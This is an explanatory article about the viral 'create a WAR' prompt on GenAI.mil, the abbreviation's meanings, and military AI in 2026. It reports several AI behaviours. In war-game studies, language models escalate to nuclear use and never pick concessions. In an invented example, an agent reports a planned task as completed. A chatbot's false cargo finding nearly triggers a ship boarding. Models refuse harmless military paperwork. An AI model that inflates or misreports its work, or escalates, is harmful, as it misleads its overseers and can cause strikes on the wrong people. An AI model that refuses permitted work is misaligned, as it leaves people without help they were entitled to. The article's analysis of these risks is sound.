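The abbreviation has been used outside the military for at least two decades. Companies that drill for oil and gas in American waters send regular reports to the Department of the Interior. The department's offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), publishes a collection of them that goes back to April 2004. BSEE's *eWell Weekly Activity Report (WAR) Online Query* calls them "Weekly Activity Reports (WAR)". The *eWell WAR Online Query Field Definitions*, from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), another Interior agency,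 lists the database's columns. One of them, WAR_START_DT, holds the first day of the period a report covers, but someone who saw only the name could take it for the date a war began.

The same reports have a second official name. By October 2004, the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, used a form for them titled *Well Activity Report (WAR)*. According to a note on the form, it replaced the "Weekly Activity Report". The current federal regulation, eCFR's *What are the well activity reporting requirements?*, also uses the name "Well Activity Report" and requires companies to file one every week. The databases kept the old name, so Interior uses "WAR" for both names.

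Other parts of the government use different names for similar summaries. *EP 1165-2-1*, a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet on its policies, describes a "Weekly Significant Activities Report (WSAR)" that gave the head of the Corps a quick view of achievements, decisions and important meetings. The text probably dates from the 1990s, since it mentions the National Performance Review, a Clinton administration reform program.

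In 2025 the Department of Defense used another name for a weekly report. That February the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, asked federal civilians for about five bullet points on what they had done the previous week. The department at first told its staff to wait, then made the task compulsory. Its *Guidance for DoD Civilian Employees on Responding to the OPM Email* (2025) directed supervisors to put the bullet points into "weekly situation reports".

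| Date of the document | Organisation | Name of the report | Abbreviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 1990s | U.S. Army Corps of Engineers | Weekly Significant Activities Report | WSAR |
| By October 2004 | Minerals Management Service | Well Activity Report, previously Weekly Activity Report | WAR |
| March 2025 | Department of Defense | Weekly situation report | None given |
| October 2025 | BSEE | Weekly Activity Report | WAR |
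| November 2025 | 2d Theater Signal Brigade (Slack) | Weekly Activity Report | WAR |
| June 2026 | Federal regulations (eCFR) | Well Activity Report | WAR |
| Undated | BOEM | Weekly Activity Report | WAR |
| July 2026 | Defense official, to Newsweek | Weekly Action Report | WAR |

"Weekly Activity Report" is the most common expansion here, and "Weekly Action Report" appears only in the official's own statement. The office in Hawaii may use "Action", or the official may have misremembered the word. The difference matters little, because Slack and the official were both describing a short account of a week's work for someone higher up.

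The official's claim that the report was standard throughout the department is less well supported. Weekly summaries are common there, but the department's guidance and the Corps of Engineers' pamphlet show that the name varies. People can also work in government without ever seeing the abbreviation. A NASA acronym list archived in 2008 has no entry for WAR, though staff at different NASA centres contributed the entries, so the omission may only mean that nobody thought to add it.

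### The case for the literal reading

Anyone who takes the prompt literally has to believe that "WAR" meant armed conflict, that the officer's tool was suitable for starting or planning one, and that the department knowingly published the request.

The wording offers little support for the literal reading. People start, wage, fight or plan wars but seldom speak of creating one, whereas "create" is an ordinary verb for a document. An agent is also a natural choice for a report that an office has to write every week. The capitals don't favour either meaning, because the whole visible prompt is in capitals. Neither does the "a" in "a WAR", which fits both a war and a report.

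The legible text stops at "WAR", so the next word could have been "GAME", "PLAN" or "SCENARIO". An officer at a training session could have asked for help with a war game, which would make the official's explanation wrong but the prompt still innocent. However, the official named the officer and the task, and nothing in the visible text contradicts that account.

GenAI.mil bans secret information, which makes it a poor place to plan a war. But the ban doesn't stop anyone from typing a foolish request, so it can't show what the officer meant. The training session is better evidence, because it was meant to help Navy staff with their daily work. Officials had also already promoted GenAI.mil for writing reports, as *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) described five weeks before the picture.

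It was reasonable to wonder whether an agent "to create a WAR" was meant for combat, because the US military does want AI agents for that purpose. A month before the picture, Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on one such tool and on continuing concerns about how much power software agents should have. But a targeting tool for commanders is weak evidence of what a naval officer was doing on an office website.

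The department chose to publish the photograph, but it's less clear whether anyone in the CTO office read the prompt first. If someone did, posting it suggests that they knew the abbreviation or saw nothing alarming in it, since an office trying to hide a war plan would be unlikely to publish it. If nobody read the laptop's screen, the publication is evidence of careless checking but not of what the prompt meant.

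A weekly report is therefore by far the most likely meaning of WAR. The abbreviation existed, an Army office was already using a language model to write these reports, and the training was for office work. This evidence makes the official's account plausible, but none of it comes from the laptop in Hawaii. The unreadable part of the prompt would probably settle the question.

### How a language model would read the word

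Whatever the officer meant, Gemini would have interpreted "WAR" using the words around it. A language model splits a prompt into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. At first, the numbers for "WAR" are the same whatever the sentence is about. The model then passes them through many layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention adjusts a token's numbers according to the tokens that came before it. If "weekly" and "office" came earlier, the numbers for "WAR" move towards those for other kinds of report. Words after "WAR" also affect the answer, because the model begins its answer only once it has processed the whole prompt.

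Without such clues, the model relies on what was common in its training text, where "war" nearly always means armed conflict. Adding the word "weekly" can change this a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds are 1 to 20 that "WAR" means a report in a bare request like this one, and that "weekly" is 200 times as likely to appear in a request for a report as in a request about armed conflict. Multiplying the two gives odds of 200 to 20, or 10 to 1, which raises the probability of a report from about 5 percent to about 91 percent. A language model doesn't do this calculation as a separate step, but training pushes its predictions in the same direction.

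Three versions of the request show what the model would have to work with:

- **"I need help building an agent to create a WAR."** The verb and the mention of an agent point weakly to a document, while the commonest meaning of the word points to conflict. The model might guess correctly, offer to build a war game, ask what the letters stand for or refuse.
- **"I need help building an agent to create my weekly WAR."** Nobody has a weekly war, so the model can tell that this is probably some regular piece of work. It might still put "Weekly Activity Report" at the top when the office says "Action". That mistake is easy to see and takes seconds to correct.
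- **"I need help building an agent to create a Weekly Action Report."** The model no longer has to interpret "WAR". It does have to interpret "Action", which could refer to things the office has done or things it still has to do. The official said that the report summarised accomplishments. An agent that took the other meaning would produce a list of tasks for next week.

The full name is therefore better than the abbreviation, but it is still incomplete as a description. "Write a short list of what my office finished this week" would be clearer than any of the three, even to a model that had never seen the abbreviation.

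Users can also tell a model to ask clarifying questions, as Ragan advised his Army Reserve class. Without that instruction, the model may guess. For the bare request "create a WAR," the question "What does WAR stand for?" would be enough. After giving this advice, Ragan ran several prompts to compare general requests with more detailed ones, Rayno reported.

A wrong guess would do little harm at this stage. Instructions for a war game look nothing like instructions for a weekly report, so the officer would notice the mistake in the preview and correct it.

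Refusals are a more awkward problem for military users, because companies train their models to turn down some requests for help with violence, and soldiers and sailors use violent words for ordinary work. A clerk may need to correct the spelling in a document about missile strikes or make a timetable for weapons training. A model that reacts mainly to the vocabulary will refuse these harmless requests, but one trained to ignore it may help with something it should have refused. The surrounding text is again the best guide, since a request to shorten a paragraph about a strike differs from a request to choose a target.

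The official said the officer was building the agent, which suggests that Gemini didn't refuse, or at least that a refusal didn't end the attempt. The accounts of the picture don't include Gemini's reply, so it isn't known whether Gemini recognised the abbreviation, asked about it or relied on the unreadable words.

### How the name "Department of War" adds to the confusion

The department's second name puts the word "war" into a lot of text unrelated to fighting, such as letterheads, job titles and software notices. In the CTO office's post, the name made the prompt's literal meaning easier to notice. The prompt would still have looked odd in a post from the "Department of Defense", but the joke would have been less obvious.

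The Department of War shortens its name to "DoW", as in "DoW CIO" for its chief information officer. This usage appears in an acronym list in the department's *OSW Records Disposition Schedules* (2026), current as of 7 July, where OSW stands for the Office of the Secretary of War. Staff referring to the department would therefore have little reason to write "a WAR".

Mentioning the Department of War in a language model's instructions could make either reading of "WAR" more likely. The name indicates that the user works for a military organisation, where an unfamiliar word in capitals may well be an abbreviation. But it also introduces the word "war" before the user has typed anything, in a setting where armed conflict is a normal subject. Adding "weekly" to the prompt would clarify the request much more than adding the department's name.

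Offices can also avoid the problem by giving the report a different name. The Corps of Engineers, for example, uses "WSAR," which can't be read as the word "war."

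## AI in targeting and war planning during 2026

By late July 2026 the US military had been using language models in a war for five months, and the Pentagon had just announced agents that would suggest targets to commanders. Someone who knew this but had never heard of a weekly report called a WAR could take the prompt on the laptop in Hawaii literally, though that reading was probably wrong.

### Hegseth's speech and the dispute with Anthropic

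In January 2026 Hegseth told technology workers at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He redefined "responsible AI" as truthful systems that the department uses securely and within the law. He wanted them to work "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). He also set up a team that could waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing among the areas where barriers were slowing the department.

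A person familiar with Hegseth's thinking said the remark about fighting wars referred to Anthropic, according to *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026). Yet the department depended on Anthropic, whose Claude was then the only AI model authorized for classified work. Claude had reached classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis company, under a partnership announced in November 2024.

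The quarrel grew out of the American raid in early January that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the department took it as a possible threat to their access. Emil Michael said he imagined the software failing or refusing a request during the next such raid and leaving troops at risk. He took the problem to Hegseth, and the department's leaders realised that they had no substitute for Claude.

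In the contract talks that followed, the department asked for the right to "any lawful use" of Claude and for the removal of Anthropic's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department had accepted those limits earlier, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. When the talks failed, Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude, and the department began the blacklisting that a judge ruled illegal in August.

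The two sides disagreed about whether the law was a sufficient limit. Michael thought a supplier shouldn't be able to add its own conditions when lives might depend on the software, and he worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model". Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons, so a promise to obey the law doesn't rule them out. Michael also had a reasonable worry about depending on one company, which he addressed by bringing in others on what he called "the same exact terms". But adding suppliers doesn't settle who should set the limits. Some people at the rival companies shared Anthropic's concerns. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March over surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization".

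On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which made the department's position policy. It calls for contracts that bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that it also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

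### The war with Iran

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign it called Operation Epic Fury. In the first 24 hours, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS estimates that this was ten times the number possible before Maven.

Maven combines information from previously separate systems on a single map. In 2024, the command responsible for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that could be a target. An analyst can then confirm or correct the label. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000.

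Claude supplied Maven's language features, such as answering questions in ordinary English and looking for patterns across thousands of detections. It remained in use during the war even though the department was trying to get rid of it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* repeated a report that Claude had helped orchestrate the first 1,000 attacks. That figure describes Maven as a whole, including the computer vision, the map and the people, and doesn't show how many targets depended on anything Claude wrote.

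In the first days of the war, the United States mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that its data labelled as a military facility. NOTUS attributes the mistake to reportedly outdated data and doesn't trace it to a language model. The strike is still relevant to the use of AI, because faster software won't correct an outdated label and may leave people less time to question it.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", he said in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast.

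Some of the wartime software did tasks close to office work. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put data specialists on its operations floor, and they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, according to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). One app read diplomatic cables and picked out those that might affect the command's access to bases or airspace. Another gave the commander a morning summary of the past day's movements, including how many had run late. The app produced the summary in about 15 seconds, a task that had once taken four or five people hours.

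The morning summary was much like a weekly report, but Maven produced it and its subject was a war. The line between paperwork and operations was therefore less clear in practice than the department's answer about the picture might suggest.

### The agreements of 1 May

On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks are at Impact Levels 6 and 7, above GenAI.mil's Level 5. The stated aims included helping "warfighter decision-making", and the contracts allowed all "lawful operational use".

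The department has published little else about the terms. On 6 July, three weeks before the picture appeared, Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking for the full contracts. She asked whether the department used AI at any stage of choosing targets and, if so, how it checked that the information was accurate. She also asked why it had picked Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. In a letter of 15 March, Warren (2026) had questioned the decision to allow Grok into classified systems despite concerns at the National Security Agency and another federal agency.

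Warren noticed that the department had supported the May announcement with figures from its office software, GenAI.mil. The totals of users, prompts and agents don't show whether a model is reliable enough for military operations. They also gave readers another reason to associate combat with the agents that staff were building.

### Agent Network, from data to decision

The department launched Agent Network on 25 June, about a month before the picture. It is one of the seven projects in the January strategy, and the CDAO runs it with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents.

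The official announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, gives only an outline. Agents scan the data and present options, and a commander decides. Because Agent Network builds on the Palantir software behind Maven, public descriptions of Maven can fill in much of the rest, though the details may differ:

1. **Gathering data.** Agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. Maven's sources include satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified reports.
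2. **Finding something.** Computer-vision models mark a possible target, such as a missile launcher. In Maven, analysts are responsible for checking these labels.
3. **Working out what it means.** A language model compares the detection with earlier ones and with written intelligence, and suggests what the enemy may be doing.
4. **Offering options.** The agents present the commander with possible responses "within seconds". In Maven's demonstrations, the user compares aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
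5. **Deciding.** The commander chooses an option, asks for more information or rejects them all.
6. **Acting.** In Maven, the user can order the strike from the same screen and then watch sensor feeds to see what it did.

The department promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Earlier publicity was worded less carefully. Tom's Hardware summarised the January strategy as describing a project for "AI-driven kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it.

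The human decision in step 5 is a matter of policy more than engineering. Palantir representatives told Janes, a defence publisher, that parts of their platform could automate everything except a person's approval of the target. They said the military could decide, within the law, how much to automate. The decision also depends on the earlier steps, because a commander who can reject a bad option may still not notice that the agents left out a good one.

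| | An agent for a weekly report | Agent Network |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GenAI.mil, which is unclassified | Intelligence and operational systems; Maven runs on classified networks |
| Data | An office's notes and attached files | Continuous feeds from many sensors and reports |
| Authority | Drafts text for someone to check and send | Suggests military options for a commander to approve |
| Result of an error that nobody catches | A superior believes something false about the office's week | A strike on the wrong place or people |

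People build agents on the two systems in more similar ways than the table might suggest. CSIS describes two tools in Maven, Maven Agent Studio and Maven Logic, that offer assistants with access to an organisation's data and let users build functions without writing code. A request to build an agent typed into Maven could therefore concern a real operation. But the department said the officer in Hawaii was using GenAI.mil, and the laptop showed Gemini.

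Outside experts disagreed about whether agents were ready for this work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cited Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computing per token, however hard the problem is. Sikka argued that a model therefore can't reliably do a task that needs more computing than its tokens allow. This does limit a single answer, but agents can avoid much of the problem by working in many steps and handing calculations to ordinary software. Sikka's argument also doesn't show which military tasks are too hard.

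Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, had seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he was more concerned about a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". A defense intelligence official outside the program was enthusiastic about staff building their own agents but expected governing them all to be nearly impossible.

### Language models in simulated wars

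Researchers have also tested what language models do when they are in charge of a country. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

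On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and announced an intention. It then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The options were shown as descriptions without numbers, so the models had to work out which were more extreme. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident was informed.

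At least one side made nuclear threats or gestures in every game, and in 95 percent of games both did. Payne reports the more serious steps as percentages. Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so they convert to these counts:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
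|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14, both through accidents |

Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a time limit. In one timed game, it held back until near the end, then chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident turned into all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. The officer in Hawaii was also using a Gemini model, but a model's moves in a war game don't show how well it can summarize an office's weekly work.

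Two experiments from 2024 had similar results. Payne recounts that Rivera and colleagues found several models prone to escalation in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models were significantly more aggressive and that the scenario's wording strongly affected the models' behavior.

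These results have limited value as forecasts. Payne's models played a competitive game with a winner, and the instructions described the leader of one of the two imaginary countries as tolerant of risk. The accidents could only make matters worse. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other details. The experiment included only 21 games and had no human players for comparison. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

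No military has announced plans to let a language model run a nuclear crisis. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that tests of models show little about their use in a military hierarchy under time pressure, where people may rely too heavily on the software or lose their own skills. People could therefore make a real system safer than the simulations suggest by rejecting bad advice, but not if they approve whatever the model recommends.

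One of Payne's findings does bear on a system like Agent Network. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in the tournament, even when it was losing. The closest they came was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of their choices. If a model that advises a commander has the same tendency, it may leave out options that would calm a crisis, even though the commander is still "in charge of every decision".

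### Arguments about speed

Officials' main argument for AI in war is that the faster side has an advantage. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told senators on 30 April that AI helped with "targeting cycles" and many other tasks, and that the country had to stay ahead. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said that staff once had to move information by hand between eight or nine systems to get from spotting a target to striking it. Maven lets them do this in one system. Ending the manual copying probably prevents some mistakes as well as saving time.

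Several former officers accept this argument up to a point. Joseph Votel, a retired general, supports using AI to help select targets because it can search far more data than people can. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the important distinction was between AI "supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) suggests that some people inside the chain of command were also cautious.

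In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), former Army Ranger Ray Ramos argues for human judgement by describing his own worst mistake. In Afghanistan in 2009, he gave the order to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos says AI might have noticed a contradiction in the evidence, but he still opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat, where a figure in a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. He is more open to autonomous weapons in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is less to confuse them.

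Ramos's story supports using AI as a check at least as well as it supports human judgement, since his own judgement failed. But he also did something software can't do when he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

Keeping a person in the process may not help much if that person has no time to think. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not guarantee human control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Tech Policy Press describes a hypothetical case in which a model invents part of an intelligence assessment, the assessment feeds into a targeting recommendation, and someone approves the recommendation within seconds. Each step resembles something the department already does or plans to do.

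It may also be hard to learn from mistakes. When journalists and others asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it couldn't determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press. Without records of when AI was used, nobody can tell whether the faster process makes more errors or fewer.

### The rules on human judgement

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require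 a human in the loop (Horowitz, 2025). The "appropriate" level of judgment can differ between weapons, and it can permit a weapon to pick its own targets after a person has decided to use it.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* may not cover Agent Network. The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and software that only suggests targets doesn't fire anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the whole kill chain, including its software, as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it could also bring much ordinary military software under rules meant for weapons.

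NSPM-11 gave the department until 3 September, 90 days from 5 June, to update the directive. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, thought this was too fast. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and warned that an enemy might trick hastily introduced systems into doing so. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in late July, three days before the picture appeared, Tan (2026) was still arguing about what the update should contain. The department doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December.

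Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring the military's drone operations together, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for establishing it, Vincent reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

Congress may put some of the existing policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force with commanders and operators, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. NOTUS notes that the draft doesn't say what human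 judgment involves, so it would make the directive's phrase harder to change without making it clearer.

The United States and China also discussed AI when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Human involvement alone would be a weak safeguard, because a commander who approves a suggested target after a few seconds is still involved in the decision.

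## September to December 2026: errors in AI-written military reports and the checks on them

Even if the agent in Hawaii only wrote a weekly report, the officer's superiors needed to be able to trust it. Officials had been praising AI-written reports for months, mostly for how quickly staff could produce them. In September, CNN revealed that a false one had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

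### Drafting reports for Congress

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, used reports to Congress as an example of what GenAI.mil could do when he spoke at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, on 12 June (ChatAI, *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, 2026). He described loading all the papers for an annual report into the tool and having it draft the report. He said the tool could do in five hours a job that would otherwise take "200 hours of staffing time" (Fortune, 2026).

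That would save 97.5 percent of the time. The remark sounds more like an illustration than a measurement, though, since Michael referred only to a yearly report "on this thing". It is also unclear whether the five hours include checking. A report that takes 200 hours presumably draws on many documents, and anyone verifying the draft has to go back to them. If the five hours include that work, nobody is likely to have reread many of the documents.

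The appeal of AI-written reports is clear, because the department sent Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. If each one took 200 hours, which is surely not the case, Michael's saving would come to 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 130 full-time staff.

The evidence on quality is a story that Jacob Glassman, another official, told in April about a short-staffed team that called its work the "best report" in five years. The team had lost people who might have noticed a mistake. Hale attributes to Michael the advice that Glassman gave the team, which makes two separate anecdotes look like one. Neither story, as reported, includes an account of who compared the draft with its sources or how many errors they found.

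According to Hale, Michael also suggested that few people read many of these reports. That is a reason to spend less time on them, and perhaps to ask Congress to drop some, but a poor reason to check them less, because a mistake in a report with few readers can go uncorrected for years and then reappear in the next one.

### The Chinese ship

The ship incident took place in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That was almost two months after the picture of the laptop, so the X users who worried in July about AI creating a war couldn't have had the incident in mind.

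It began when an analyst at a special operations command, who had intelligence about the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals), according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

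The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The report circulated within the military, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third person said military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to the CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They called the operation off. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying.

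The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* misreads CNN's account when it credits a special operations analyst with finding the error. CNN wrote that the analyst had put the report together and that officials found the error. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the analyst ever checked the report.

The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific didn't respond to CNN, Schuler reports. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, didn't immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story therefore relies on several anonymous sources. Their accounts are consistent, but the public can't examine the false report or the analyst's question.

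#### Which chatbot it was

CNN didn't name the chatbot. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) points out that it isn't known whether the tool was a commercial product or one built for the government. It probably wasn't GenAI.mil, because the chatbot worked with classified intelligence and GenAI.mil isn't allowed to hold secret material. The analyst could have broken that rule, but a tool on a classified network is the simpler explanation.

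It is less clear which company's model was involved. It may have been Anthropic's Claude, but the department was bringing in other companies' models that spring, and CNN found that different organisations were using different systems. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, an official tool isn't necessarily more accurate than a commercial one.

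Special Operations Command Pacific is based in Hawaii, where the Navy training took place in July, but the accounts of the two events don't connect them. The analyst was writing about intelligence on a foreign ship, and the naval officer was building an agent to list what an office had done that week.

#### How close it came to a war

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", a claim about the evidence, and said it "almost started a war", which is a judgement about what China would have done. A boarding could have led to shooting, especially with the US already fighting in the region.

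But it might not have. Brittiney V recalls a case that the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025. That November, American special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean, seized Chinese-made components that officials believed were bound for Iran's missile program, and let the ship continue. No war followed, though this was before the American campaign against Iran. The seizure may also have made the false report easier to believe, since officials had recently seen a similar real case.

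#### Where the process failed

The reason the chatbot misidentified the cargo is unknown. Brittiney V argues that words such as "Iran", "China" and "nuclear" pushed the model towards the most dramatic story. That can happen, but the post contains no evidence that it happened here. The chatbot could equally have mixed up two ships, misread a product description or treated an ordinary industrial part as a nuclear one because it can also be used in nuclear work.

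The use of AI to format the report may have mattered as much as the original mistake. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers, "The manifest lists high-strength aluminium tubes, which might be suitable for centrifuges." When someone asks for this in the format of an intelligence report, the first line becomes, "Vessel is transporting centrifuge components." The new version omits "might" and no longer appears in a chat window, which would have reminded readers that the claim came from a chatbot. It looks as if a trained analyst wrote it and a supervisor read it.

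An agent that writes a weekly report also puts rough material into a standard format. In the invented example of the computer-support office, the agent, in doing this, reported a backup test as completed when it was only planned for that afternoon. The stakes are very different, but in both cases the reader can't tell from the finished document that anything is wrong.

Analysts made mistakes before chatbots, and outdated data can be deadly without any known error by a language model, as in the strike on the Iranian girls' school. One of CNN's sources thought the difference with AI was speed: "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Writing an intelligence report by hand takes time, but an analyst who has to find a source for each sentence may notice that one is missing. A tool that writes the sentences saves that work but also removes this chance to catch the gap.

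An ordinary check stopped the operation. Officials went back to the intelligence behind the report, but only once armed personnel were preparing to board and the consequences of a mistake were obvious. No such moment arises with a weekly report, so someone with no particular reason to look would have to catch a false line in one.

### Research on summary errors and over-trust

Experiments with other kinds of text give some idea of how often such mistakes happen. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten language models and looked for conclusions broader than those in the original, as when "the drug was effective in this trial" becomes "the drug is effective". ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison,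 the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization as summaries by human experts.

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, so an instruction such as "Add nothing that is not in the notes" may not solve it.

The result applies only partly to a weekly report. Scientific articles are long and full of qualifications, while an office's notes may run to five lines and have fewer qualifications to lose. But the mistakes are similar, in that a small change in grammar turns a limited statement into a stronger one while the names and numbers stay correct.

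*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reported worse figures, but they are less relevant here. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20 percent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The officer in Hawaii was also using Gemini, but the assistants in the study had to find their own material on the web. An agent for a weekly report receives its notes from the user, so it can't choose a bad source in the same way.

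The ship case looks more like the news study, because the chatbot combined information from several sources. To check the answer, an analyst would have had to work out which source each part came from.

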